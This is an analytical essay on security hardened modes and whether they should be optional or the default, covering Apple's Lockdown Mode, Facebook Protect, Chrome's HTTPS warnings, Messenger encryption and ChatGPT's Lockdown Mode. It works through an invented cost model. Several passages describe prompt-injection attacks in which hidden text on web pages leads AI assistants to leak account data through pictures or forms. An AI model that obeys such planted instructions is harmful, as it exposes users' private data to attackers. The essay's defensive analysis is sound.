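At-risk users may also be more likely than others to lose all their keys at once. The FBI took several of Hannah Natanson's devices in one search, and someone who has to leave home in a hurry may leave both a laptop and a security key behind. Keeping a recovery key in another building or with a trusted friend would remove much of this risk, but the owner would then have one more secret to protect.

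## Can the people most at risk be identified and reached?

A strict protection can be worth its drawbacks for a dissident but not for most people. If it is optional, it helps the dissident only if she hears about it and realises it is meant for people like her, or if someone else realises this and tells her.

### Who counts as at risk

Warford, Matthews and colleagues, in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 95 research papers on groups with unusual security problems, including journalists, refugees, children and sex workers. They found ten risk factors that make an attack more likely or more harmful:

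- Three come from society: laws and politics, marginalisation, and social norms, such as a family's expectation that women share their phones.
- Three come from relationships: knowing the attacker personally, relying on someone else for help, and having access to other at-risk people. An attacker may go after a journalist to get at her sources, for example.
- Four are personal: prominence, a shortage of time or money, accessibility needs that technology serves badly, and access to something valuable, such as patients' records.

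The factors can also reinforce each other. Everyone on a political campaign may handle sensitive material, but attackers are more likely to target the prominent politicians.

Hardened modes help with only some of this. An abusive partner may know the phone's passcode and can then read the messages directly, which Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent. At-risk people can also have conflicting needs. *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users* (Matthews, Bursztein and colleagues), which draws on more than nine years of work at Google, gives the example of browsing history. An activist facing arrest may want to delete all of it at once, while a woman whose partner checks her phone may need to delete single entries because an empty history would make him suspicious.

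The ten factors are also far too common to identify who needs a hardened mode. *Who Is At Risk?* (Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,001 American adults and reported that 85% identified strongly with at least one factor. (The paper's breakdown, in which 17.4% had none, implies about 83%.) The average was three factors. Nearly half said they lacked the time or money to be safer online or to recover from an attack, and 16% felt targeted by governments or political groups.

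These answers measure how people see themselves. The questions were new and unvalidated, and some were very loose. For example, a person could count as having a risk factor by disagreeing that technology generally works well for them. Feeling targeted by a government is also very different from having Pegasus on one's phone. Still, the survey makes it hard to treat at-risk users as a rare exception, unless the attack in question is itself rare.

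### Why people miss their own risk

Someone's risk can change overnight. Matthews and colleagues mention a post that goes viral, a relationship that turns abusive and the loss of a job. They warn that people may not notice the change until they are under attack, when it is too late for prevention. A person who read about Lockdown Mode two years ago and sensibly decided against it has no particular reason to reconsider.

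Even people who know their work is dangerous may not think about the security of their phones. Mader and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which only 5 of 50 Black Lives Matter activists mentioned worries about hacking or flaws in their devices. The activists may have been right to worry more about other things, but the finding suggests that few of them would have looked for a hardened mode. Journalists seem more aware of surveillance than they used to be, but almost a decade after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of Western governments' spying, an LSE blog post concluded that most still didn't know how to protect themselves effectively.

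People who know they are at risk may not have time to protect themselves. Warford and colleagues quote a human rights activist from an earlier study who asked, "Should I spend half a day figuring out digital security, or do work?" Campaign staff have an election date to meet, and emergency-room staff have patients waiting. In one study they reviewed, only a minority of people on US political campaigns used the strongest kind of two-factor sign-in, although phishing was common. Sometimes the protection isn't available. Sudanese activists couldn't turn on two-factor sign-in for one social media platform because US sanctions stopped the platform from accepting Sudanese phone numbers.

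The companies' own descriptions can also discourage people from turning these modes on. Apple says of the attacks Lockdown Mode addresses, "Most people are never targeted by attacks of this nature." This is true, and it probably saves many people from putting up with slower web pages for no reason. But readers have to judge for themselves whether they are at risk, and many at-risk users get this wrong.

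A reader wrote to an advice column at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in security, to ask whether Lockdown Mode was still worth recommending, since Apple made it sound useful only to a very rare group. Martin Shelton replied that he took the same words to mean the opposite, that journalists might need it because of what they do. One letter can't show how common the misunderstanding is, but Apple could easily make it less likely. The passage that puzzled the reader names no occupations, and Apple could add the ones its page on spyware warnings already lists as frequent targets: journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats.

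Opting in to a hardened mode is demanding, because people have to know that it exists, recognise their own danger and find the time to turn it on, usually before anything has gone wrong.

### Apple's warnings

Apple tells some people that they are targets, which spares them the second of these steps. Since 2021, it has sent threat notifications several times a year to users it believes mercenary spyware has individually targeted. Apple says the warning appears on the iPhone's lock screen, in its settings, in an email, and in a banner when the user signs in to their Apple account. Apple uses the warning to recommend Lockdown Mode, and it also strongly suggests getting expert help, for instance from Access Now's helpline.

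Apple has notified people in more than 150 countries. A wave in April 2024 reached people in 92 countries, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns Users in 92 Countries About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2024), and one in August 2026 reached people in 110. In Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), the researcher John Scott-Railton says that the number and geographic spread of people posting about the August warnings were "pretty unprecedented", and that many more recipients would never go public. Apple doesn't publish how many people it notifies, but the warnings get at least some of them to act. Access Now and the security company iVerify both saw a jump in requests for help, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *In apparent spike, Apple alerts wave of users to mercenary spyware*.

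The warnings also reach people who would never have guessed they were targets. Ciro Pellegrino, an Italian journalist, received one that mentioned only "advanced mercenary spyware". Citizen Lab examined his phone and confirmed in June 2025 that someone had used Paragon's spyware against him. Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* says in its headline that nobody seems to know why. If Pellegrino couldn't explain why he was a target, a sentence on a settings screen would hardly have persuaded him beforehand that he was one.

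Apple sends these warnings after it detects signs of an attack, when the attacker may already have copied everything. Lockdown Mode can still help against the next attempt. Apple can't warn people about attacks it misses, so not receiving a warning is weak evidence of safety. It also won't say what triggered a warning, because attackers could use that information to avoid detection, so recipients and the people helping them have little information to work with. The Freedom of the Press Foundation tells journalists to try Lockdown Mode without waiting for a warning.

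### Trainers, helplines and newsrooms

Organisations that already work with at-risk people can reach them earlier. In a 2026 report, the International Federation of Journalists recommended iPhones with Lockdown Mode switched on, according to Newsreel Asia's *How Journalists Can Protect Themselves Against a Global Surveillance Industry*. In the United States, the non-profit Defending Digital Campaigns trains political staff.

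A trainer can ask what a reporter works on and who might be angry about it, and be frank about the drawbacks. Shelton uses Lockdown Mode every day but warns that it has sometimes blocked text messages to or from unfamiliar numbers, including a few from people he wanted to talk to. Plain text messages are supposed to work as before, so a reporter who relied on Apple's description might not suspect the mode if they stopped hearing from a source.

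Some organisations go further and make the decision for the people at risk. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists required two-factor sign-in and encrypted email from the reporters who worked on the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies. Nearly 400 journalists took part, and many had little experience with secure tools. They didn't have to judge their own risk, because the consortium understood it and set the rules. It also provided support and made the tools convenient enough to use.

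That approach requires an employer or project with the authority to set rules. Charities that help survivors of trafficking are often reluctant to impose rules. One staff member told researchers that she suggested turning off location tracking but left the choice to the survivors, because "We don't want to be telling them what to do." Freelancers and local activists who don't belong to an organisation may never meet a trainer. Partner organisations probably give the best advice, but they can give it only to people they know.

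### Facebook's compulsory programme

Meta used the most forceful method, which was to make protection compulsory. Facebook Protect, first tested in 2018, covered people whom hackers were especially likely to target, such as human rights defenders, journalists and government officials. The programme monitored their accounts for attacks and required two-factor sign-in. In *Expanding Facebook Protect To More Countries*, Gleicher (2021) reported that adoption in these groups had passed 90% within a month in early tests. Meta had also simplified enrolment and improved customer support, so the result doesn't show how much compulsion achieved by itself. But those two changes alone seem very unlikely to have brought adoption close to 90%, given how few people ordinarily turn on two-factor sign-in.

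By December 2021 more than 1.5 million accounts had enabled Facebook Protect, and nearly 950,000 of these were new to two-factor sign-in. The remaining third or so presumably had it already. That share is a rare estimate of uptake among people at high risk, and it is far above the 2.6% that Twitter reported for all its active accounts at about the same time. It is probably too high for the whole group Meta had identified as likely targets, since people who already had a second factor had less to do to join. Most of that group therefore seem to have been relying on a password alone.

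Enrolment passed 9 million in May 2022. Meta gave people 14 days to enrol after notifying them, and anyone who missed the deadline had to enrol at their next login.

Facebook Protect locked some people out of their accounts in March 2022. Meta's email about the programme had the subject line "Your account requires advanced security from Facebook Protect", and 9to5Mac's *Facebook locked out users who didn't set up Facebook Protect* (2022) describes it as looking like spam. Many careful people ignored it, as security training had taught them to, and lost access after the March 17 deadline. SoyaCincau (2022) reported that some then couldn't get back in because the text-message and security-key options didn't work. According to ProPakistani, some of those locked out had already enrolled, and others had never received a request. Gleicher, then Meta's head of security policy, said the company was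 looking into "isolated examples", but Meta didn't say how many there were. Apple avoids part of this problem by never asking users to click anything in its warnings and by letting them check the warnings on their account page.

Meta now calls the programme Advanced Protection, which is also Google's name for its Android mode. Meta describes its programme as "required for certain accounts" and doesn't offer it on WhatsApp.

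Compulsion suits two-factor sign-in much better than it would suit a hardened mode, because a second factor is only a small burden on people who don't need it. If one user in 10,000 were a target of serious spies, a million users would include 100 targets. A company that could identify 90% of targets while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else would find 90 of them and also flag about 10,000 other people. Asking those 10,000 to register a passkey is reasonable, but taking agent mode and live browsing away from them would be much harder to defend. The company would also have created a list of probable dissidents and journalists, which some governments would want.

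OpenAI made Advanced Account Security compulsory for security professionals with special access. It did not need to find them, because they had already applied to the company and proved who they were.

### When attacks spread to everyone

Apple's approach assumes that the most dangerous attacks stay confined to a few people. This is reasonable for new spyware, which costs millions of dollars and stops working once somebody discovers it and Apple fixes the flaws. An attacker who used it on everyone would soon lose it. But the assumption can fail for older spyware, as the history of Coruna shows.

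Coruna is an exploit kit, a package of ready-made attacks that checks which phone is visiting a web page and picks an attack to match. It contains 23 exploits for iPhones running versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced it through three sets of users in 2025:

- In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it in highly targeted operations.
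- By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it on many Ukrainian websites, including online shops and the sites of local services. It attacked only selected iPhone users in a particular area.
- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial and gambling sites. These attacked iPhone users wherever they were. The software emptied cryptocurrency wallets and searched people's notes for phrases such as "bank account".

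Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. iVerify called it the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

By the third stage, anyone with an old version of iOS and an interest in cryptocurrency could be a victim. The exploit kit stopped if it detected Lockdown Mode, so the mode would have protected ordinary people whom Apple had told they would probably never need it. MacRumors' *This iOS Exploit Kit Has 23 Attacks* (2026) says in its headline that the mode "Stops It Cold". That gives the mode a little too much credit, because the kit also stopped when the user was in private browsing, which isn't designed to block exploits.

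But software updates, which demand much less of users than Lockdown Mode, would have protected most of the victims. In January 2024, almost two years before the criminals' campaign, Apple had fixed the browser flaw used against the newest of these iPhones. Anyone who had installed the updates was safe from the kit, and Google recommended Lockdown Mode only for people who couldn't update. Coruna is therefore a better argument for automatic updates than for putting everyone in a hardened mode. Ordinary iPhone users benefit because Apple usually has time to fix a flaw between an exploit's first, expensive use and its later mass use.

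### Does prompt injection pick its victims?

That delay mostly disappears with prompt injection. The attacker needs only a few sentences of text, which are easy to write and reuse, so he has no reason to save them for an important target. The instructions that Chaikin and Sahib hid in a Reddit comment would have worked against anyone who asked the same browser to summarise the page. An AI company can respond faster than a phone maker because it can update a model or filter on its own servers for all its users at once, but no update repairs the underlying weakness the way a patch repairs a flaw in iOS.

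When an attack is planted on a public page, the victim's identity matters less than what their assistant can access. Suppose a famous politician uses ChatGPT to polish speeches and has connected nothing to it, while an unknown bookkeeper has an assistant that can send messages and read a mailbox full of clients' bank details. If both ask for a summary of the same poisoned page, the bookkeeper has far more to lose. Her assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions for theft, while the politician's may meet only one or two, unless the speech itself is secret.

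A user's identity matters when an attacker chooses a specific victim. Someone who wants to identify a particular journalist's sources can tailor emails to her work and keep sending variations, and repeated attempts considerably raise the chance of success. The damage may also be worse than in a theft of financial data, because people can change their account numbers but an exposed source can't become anonymous again. A journalist who connects her mailbox to an AI product faces both risks, which makes her the clearest candidate for a hardened mode.

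A company can observe a user's data and tools much more easily than their identity. OpenAI can't reliably tell that someone is a dissident, but its systems necessarily record whether an account has a mailbox connected and agent mode available. It could suggest Lockdown Mode when a user connects a mailbox, without guessing their politics. This would miss, for example, a user who pastes a confidential contract into a chat without connecting anything. The company would have to examine the text itself to notice that risk.

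OpenAI's description of who should use the mode has moved in this direction. In February 2026, OpenAI intended it for executives and security teams, and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) referred to "highly security-conscious users". The "Elevated Risk" labels, by contrast, already marked features as risky regardless of who the user was.

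By June the mode was for people and teams who wanted a more conservative ChatGPT "when working with sensitive information or connected features". The help page, which Gizmodo quoted at the time, described it as designed for "people and organizations that handle sensitive data", and that wording was still there in December. Stuckey's explanation combined the earlier focus on people's identity with the later focus on their data.

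This change is probably partly marketing, since executives were natural examples while only organisations could get the mode. But the new description covers many more people. In Heung's survey, 19% said they had access to sensitive information or money that most others don't, and almost everyone has medical letters or bank statements they might one day show to a chatbot.

But OpenAI was still saying in June that most users don't need the mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*. The two statements are compatible if most people need it only occasionally, when they are working on something private. Those people would have to remember to turn on a security setting when they would probably be thinking about the task itself, such as a medical letter.

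## When should a protection be the default rather than an option?

An opt-in switch works badly for people who need a protection only occasionally, because they have to remember to turn it on. Making the protection the default would take functionality away from millions of people whom nobody was going to attack. The disagreement over ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is largely about which of these problems is worse.

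### Willison, Stuckey and the burden on users

Willison took the mode's existence as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings won't stop a determined attacker from stealing data. Stuckey replied that the mode is for people at elevated risk, but didn't deny Willison's point.

Willison considers what a determined attacker could do, while Stuckey considers who is likely to face one. Neither says how often attacks succeed against ordinary accounts with the standard protections on, which would settle the disagreement. Stuckey's position is easy to accept if the rate is one account in a million each year, but if it is one in a hundred, OpenAI is exposing many people to attack for the sake of live browsing.

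Critics say optional protections make users do the company's job. On Instagram, for example, Meta offered optional end-to-end encryption, which lets only the devices in a conversation, and not Meta, read the messages. According to Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs*, the option existed only in "some areas" and users had to turn it on separately for each chat. Meta withdrew it on May 8, 2026, saying that very few people had used it. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected to Meta blaming users. It was not surprised by the low use, since turning encryption on took four steps and few people knew about it.

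An option that few people use is also easy to remove, as Sifaoui (2026) points out in *Built to fail*. WhatsApp has encrypted messages by default since 2016, and removing that would be politically very difficult. Meta removed Instagram's optional encryption with just one statement from a spokesperson. Low use may not have been the only reason, because the change also meant Meta could scan messages again eleven days before it had to comply with a new American law on removing intimate images. Sifaoui doesn't claim to know whether the timing was deliberate.

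When OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, it defended optional settings by arguing that some users may be comfortable with the risks of connected features, and that users should be able to decide whether and how to use them. For example, a historian who uses ChatGPT only to search public archives has a good reason to refuse a mode that limits browsing to old copies of web pages, and forcing it on her would override a sensible decision.

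It might also drive her to a less safe tool. If ChatGPT won't open an archive's website, she might install a browser extension from a developer she has never heard of. A company can't easily measure this, because it stops getting data from people once they leave. The closest evidence in AI products comes from Claude Code, where many developers responded to constant permission prompts by switching to the mode that skips all the checks. They stayed with the same product but had less protection than a milder default would have given them.

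The argument that people should choose their own protections is much stronger against compulsory protections than against defaults, since anyone can turn a default off. It also assumes that people have the information they need to choose. Very few could estimate their risk of prompt injection, and a protection that is off by default gives them no reason to try. However, a protection that is on by default still wastes the time of everyone who has to find the setting to turn it off.

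### A rule, with an invented example

These arguments are hard to weigh without some idea of the amounts involved. A protection helps a person when

e × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that someone successfully attacks that person in a given year without the protection, and L is the loss if it happens. The share of those attacks that the protection stops is e, and c is the yearly capability cost, expressed in money. (L and c mean something different in Carroll and colleagues' model of defaults.)

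Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10,000 are at risk. The numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 2% of the at-risk users and 0.02% of the others suffer a successful attack, and each victim loses $10,000. A hardened mode would stop 80% of these attacks, but it would cost each user $20 a year in lost features and wasted time. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, that is equivalent to losing about ten seconds a day.

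For an at-risk user, the mode prevents an expected loss of $160 a year (0.8 × 0.02 × $10,000) and costs $20, so the user gains $140. For anyone else it prevents an expected loss of $1.60 and costs the same $20, so the user loses $18.40.

The company could leave the mode optional, in which case 20% of the at-risk users and nobody else would turn it on. It could make the mode compulsory for at-risk users and reach 90% of them, roughly the share Meta reported from early tests of Facebook Protect. Or it could turn the mode on for everyone. The last column of the table shows the results if engineers reduced the cost to $1 a year.

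| Arrangement | Attacks prevented each year | Net gain if c = $20 | Net gain if c = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, reaching 20% of at-risk users | 32 | $280,000 | $318,000 |
| Compulsory, reaching 90% of at-risk users | 144 | $1.26 million | $1.43 million |
| On for all users | 318 | −$16.8 million | $2.18 million |

Turning the mode on for everyone prevents ten times as many attacks as making it optional. It is still a very bad choice at $20, but at $1 it is the best of the three.

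The table also shows why a company can't solve the whole problem by finding its at-risk users. In this example, an ordinary user is a hundred times less likely to suffer an attack than an at-risk user, but there are 99 times as many ordinary users. Without the mode, attackers succeed against 200 at-risk users and 198 ordinary users each year, so about half the expected harm falls on people whom no sensible company would put in a hardened mode. To help them, the company needs a protection with few enough drawbacks to give to everyone.

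### Which assumptions change the answer?

Whether a hardened mode should be the default depends mostly on its cost to users. Ordinary users benefit only if the mode costs them less than $1.60 a year, or about five minutes of their time. Turning it on for everyone produces a net gain at any cost up to about $3.18 a year, because at-risk users gain so much. Between those two figures, each ordinary user loses a little and at-risk users become much safer. A company might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it shouldn't tell ordinary users that the change is for their own good.

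The example also unrealistically assumes that the mode costs every user the same amount. Suppose instead that half the users never use the restricted features and lose nothing, while the other half would lose $40 a year, so the average is still $20. If the mode is on by default and every user in the second half spends three minutes turning it off, at a cost of $1 each, the net gain is about $1.1 million, compared with a loss of $16.8 million when everyone kept the mode. This is nearly as good as compulsory enrolment and doesn't require identifying who is at risk.

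However, the gain depends on people turning the mode off when they miss the features. The gain disappears if about 6% of the ordinary users who miss them go without them all year, and the research on procrastination suggests that this could easily happen. The calculation also probably overstates the default's benefit, because people who never use the restricted features are likely to have less for an attacker to steal.

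A $20 cost would be justified for ordinary users only if their yearly chance of a successful attack were at least 0.25%, more than twelve times the figure in the example. That rate is conceivable for prompt injection, since an attacker can put the same text in front of thousands of people. But p is the chance of an attack succeeding against the protections people already have, and these have improved a great deal. Each improvement to the standard product makes a hardened mode less valuable. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, for example, there were no successful attacks on GPT-5.5 for CaMeL to prevent.

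A loss of $10,000 is also far too low a figure for some at-risk users, such as a journalist whose source goes to prison. If the loss for at-risk users were about $115,000, the benefit to them would cancel out everyone else's $18.40, but compulsory enrolment would by then gain more than $16 million. Very high stakes for a few people are therefore mainly a reason to put more effort into finding them, and they justify a default for everyone only when the company can't find them.

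Compulsory enrolment looks worse if the company often enrols the wrong people. If it wrongly enrols 1% of ordinary users, its gain at a cost of $20 falls from $1.26 million to about $1.08 million, and at around 7% the gain disappears. The option has a milder version of this problem, because cautious people who aren't being attacked may turn it on. About 15,000 of them would cancel out its benefits in the example, although volunteers presumably mind the restrictions less than average.

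The mode's effectiveness, e, is the hardest number to estimate because attackers adapt. Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode within months of its release to personal accounts. Attackers also have more reason to break a mode that protects everyone than one that protects 2,000 people, so a company that tests a mode on volunteers may overestimate how effective it would be as a default.

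### How Chrome made encrypted connections the default

Chrome's treatment of unencrypted web pages shows how a company can lower c until a default makes sense. Browsers fetch pages using HTTP or its encrypted form, HTTPS. On an unencrypted connection, whoever controls the network, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read the page or replace it with a hostile one. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) explain in *HTTPS by default* that an attacker needs only one such connection, and that attackers have already broken into people's devices this way.

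For years, Chrome only labelled unencrypted pages "Not Secure". DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) describe three problems with this label in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. People often don't notice it. Some unencrypted pages redirect visitors before the label can appear. The worst problem is that it appears only after the connection is made, when the user can no longer prevent anything.

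In 2022 Google added an optional Chrome setting called "Always Use Secure Connections", which tries HTTPS first and asks the user before opening a page without it. Google planned to turn the setting on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had opted in to Enhanced Safe Browsing, Chrome's stricter protection against dangerous sites. That is a large number for an optional protection, but it doesn't show what share of users opted in. On October 21, 2026, Google announced that the setting was on by default for everyone.

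Google could not have done this a decade earlier. In 2015 only about 30–45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, so users would have seen warnings all day. By around 2020 the share was 95–99%, mostly because website owners had done the work of switching. Even then, a warning for every remaining unencrypted visit would have interrupted users about once in 50 visits. Google reduced this further in several ways:

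- Chrome doesn't ask again about a site that the user visits regularly. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, the permission lapses only after two weeks without a visit.
- By default, it ignores private addresses, such as the page for setting up a home router. Certificates for these are hard to get, and an attacker has to be on the same local network to exploit them. Leaving them out raised the share of encrypted visits on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%.
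- Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Many used HTTP only to forward people to an encrypted page and had never given it any attention.

Google also tested the default on a small percentage of users first. Half of them saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. In early data from the wider rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warnings in a given week. If average users get one warning every ten weeks and spend ten seconds on it, the warnings take them less than a minute a year, which is worth about 30 cents at $20 an hour.

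This default gave up little protection. Someone whose home network contains an attacker gets no warning about private pages unless they change the setting, and anyone can still click through a warning to a hostile page. But because people rarely see these warnings, they haven't had the chance to develop the habit that made Claude Code's permission prompts so ineffective.

### What Messenger's encryption cost

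Meta made end-to-end encryption, a much more resource-intensive protection, the default in Facebook Messenger. It had been optional there since 2016, in a feature called Secret Conversations. In *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger*, Crisan (2023) announced in December 2023 that Meta would make it the default for personal messages and calls. The rollout would take several months because Messenger had more than a billion users.

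Messenger's optional encrypted version could leave out features, but ordinary users expected their old messages to appear on any device they logged in to. Meta could do this easily while it kept readable copies on its servers. Meta's *Building end-to-end security for Messenger* (2023) describes the replacement, a storage system called Labyrinth, which keeps encrypted copies on Meta's servers and leaves the keys with the user. Engineers also had to make encryption work on the Facebook website and rebuild other features one by one. Searching for stickers, for example, needed new techniques so that Meta wouldn't learn who was sending them. Some features were difficult or impossible to reproduce exactly.

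This work seems to me the strongest practical argument for defaults.

A company can leave an optional feature clumsy for years, because people who dislike it don't turn it on. Once the feature is on by default, the company has to fix the problems it causes.

Users still gave something up. They now need a six-digit PIN, or a key stored with Google or Apple, to restore old messages on a new device. Meta's *End-to-End Encryption on Messenger Explained* (2024) warns that anyone who doesn't set up one of these recovery methods may permanently lose their messages if they lose their device. According to Meta's *End-to-End Encryption* (2024), people who used Messenger on the web in a browser other than Chrome or Edge might not see all their chats. Encrypted group chats were still in testing at launch, and EFF was still waiting for them in May 2026.

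The most serious harm was to people who had no say in the decision. Meta can't scan messages it can't read, so it detects less child sexual abuse. *Briefly*, a policy paper from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, says that the centre received reports of 7 million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023, and calls Facebook's encryption the most likely factor. NZ Herald puts the totals at 36.2 million for 2023 and 29.2 million for 2024. Sifaoui cites an internal Meta estimate, revealed in a lawsuit, that default encryption could reduce the company's reports to the centre by about 65%.

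Encryption on Messenger probably doesn't explain the whole fall in reports. Reports from X, Google, Discord and Microsoft also fell by 20%, according to NZ Herald, and NCMEC partly blames companies that submitted fewer reports. The number of reports is also an imperfect measure of how many children the police can help. But a change of this size on such a large service very likely reduced detection, and the abuse presumably continued unseen.

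The rule above leaves all this out, because it counts only what happens to the person who has the protection. A company deciding on a default should add the benefits to other people, B, and the harm to other people, H:

e × p × L + B > c + H

Encrypting Messenger by default has both a large benefit and a large harm for people other than the user. It protects the person at the other end of the conversation, but it also protects criminals. People who disagree about whether Meta was right to make encryption the default mostly disagree about this benefit and harm, and a survey of users' preferences would not settle that.

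Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT seems to do little harm to others. It restricts what the assistant can send out, but OpenAI says it doesn't by itself change the records available to a company's administrators. The benefit could be large for a journalist, whose sources also benefit when nobody can steal her email. This makes a stricter default for AI assistants easier to justify than Messenger's encryption was, provided that the burden on users is reduced.

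### Between an option and a default

Making only the least disruptive restrictions the default would inconvenience users less, but attackers could switch to the exits left open. Suppose a company stopped loading pictures from unknown servers for everyone but left agent mode alone. An attacker who could no longer leak an account number through a picture could use the hidden lines on the holiday-flats page to make the agent type it into a form. Closing one exit out of four may therefore stop far less than a quarter of the attacks. Closing all the exits for part of the time is more promising.

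An AI product could turn on strict protections by default when a conversation involves sensitive data. For example, ChatGPT could browse normally until a user uploaded a bank statement or the assistant opened a mailbox, and then apply Lockdown Mode's restrictions for the rest of that conversation. The restrictions would have to apply even if the assistant had finished browsing, because a hostile page it read earlier would still be part of the model's input. They would also have to cover memory, or a prompt injection in a later, unrestricted chat could get the assistant to reveal the account number.

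In the invented example, suppose that sensitive data appears in 5% of people's use but accounts for 80% of the possible losses. If the cost falls in proportion, from $20 to $1, the mode prevents an expected loss of $1.28 a year for an ordinary user, a net gain of 28 cents. An at-risk user gains $127. The total gain is about $1.5 million, more than compulsory enrolment achieved at the full cost, and the company doesn't have to identify which users are at risk.

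The cost might not fall that far, though, because people often want an assistant's most powerful features for tasks that involve private data, such as answering email. If the cost were $2 a year, each ordinary user would lose 72 cents, although the total would still be positive. Private data can also be hard to detect. Ordinary software can tell that the assistant has opened a mailbox, but only a model could recognise that a pasted contract is confidential, and it would sometimes be wrong. A company could start with triggers that need no judgement, such as opening a mailbox.

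ChatGPT lets users turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which works well for people who have already opted in. The reverse would be to leave the mode off by default and let users turn it on for a sensitive chat, such as one about a medical letter. Instagram's encryption worked in much the same way, and hardly anyone turned it on, though its limited availability makes it an unfair test of this approach.

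It is better to start with strict settings and let people loosen them for a task, as long as the change expires automatically. ChatGPT's exception applies only to the current chat, and Chrome removes a permission after two weeks without a visit to the site. Permission-level changes in Claude in Chrome don't expire this way.

A company could also ask people how strict they want the assistant to be when they connect a mailbox. At that point they know what they are about to share, which they don't when they first open an account. The question comes before any harm is possible, unlike Chrome's old "Not Secure" label, and it comes rarely enough that people might read it. OpenAI does something similar for developers who give Codex network access, showing them a labelled screen that explains the risk.

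The timing of the question is important because each connection can look harmless by itself. A user might connect a mailbox in March, when the assistant can't browse, and turn on agent mode in June. The assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions for theft only in June, so that is when the question matters. The question should also be about something the user can judge. Most people could answer "May the assistant visit live websites in chats where it can read your email?" but not "Do you want protection from data exfiltration?"

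Many people would still click whatever let them finish fastest. To find out how many, OpenAI could show the question to a random half of the users who meet the three conditions and keep the present default for the other half. It could then count how many in each group have the restrictions on a month later.
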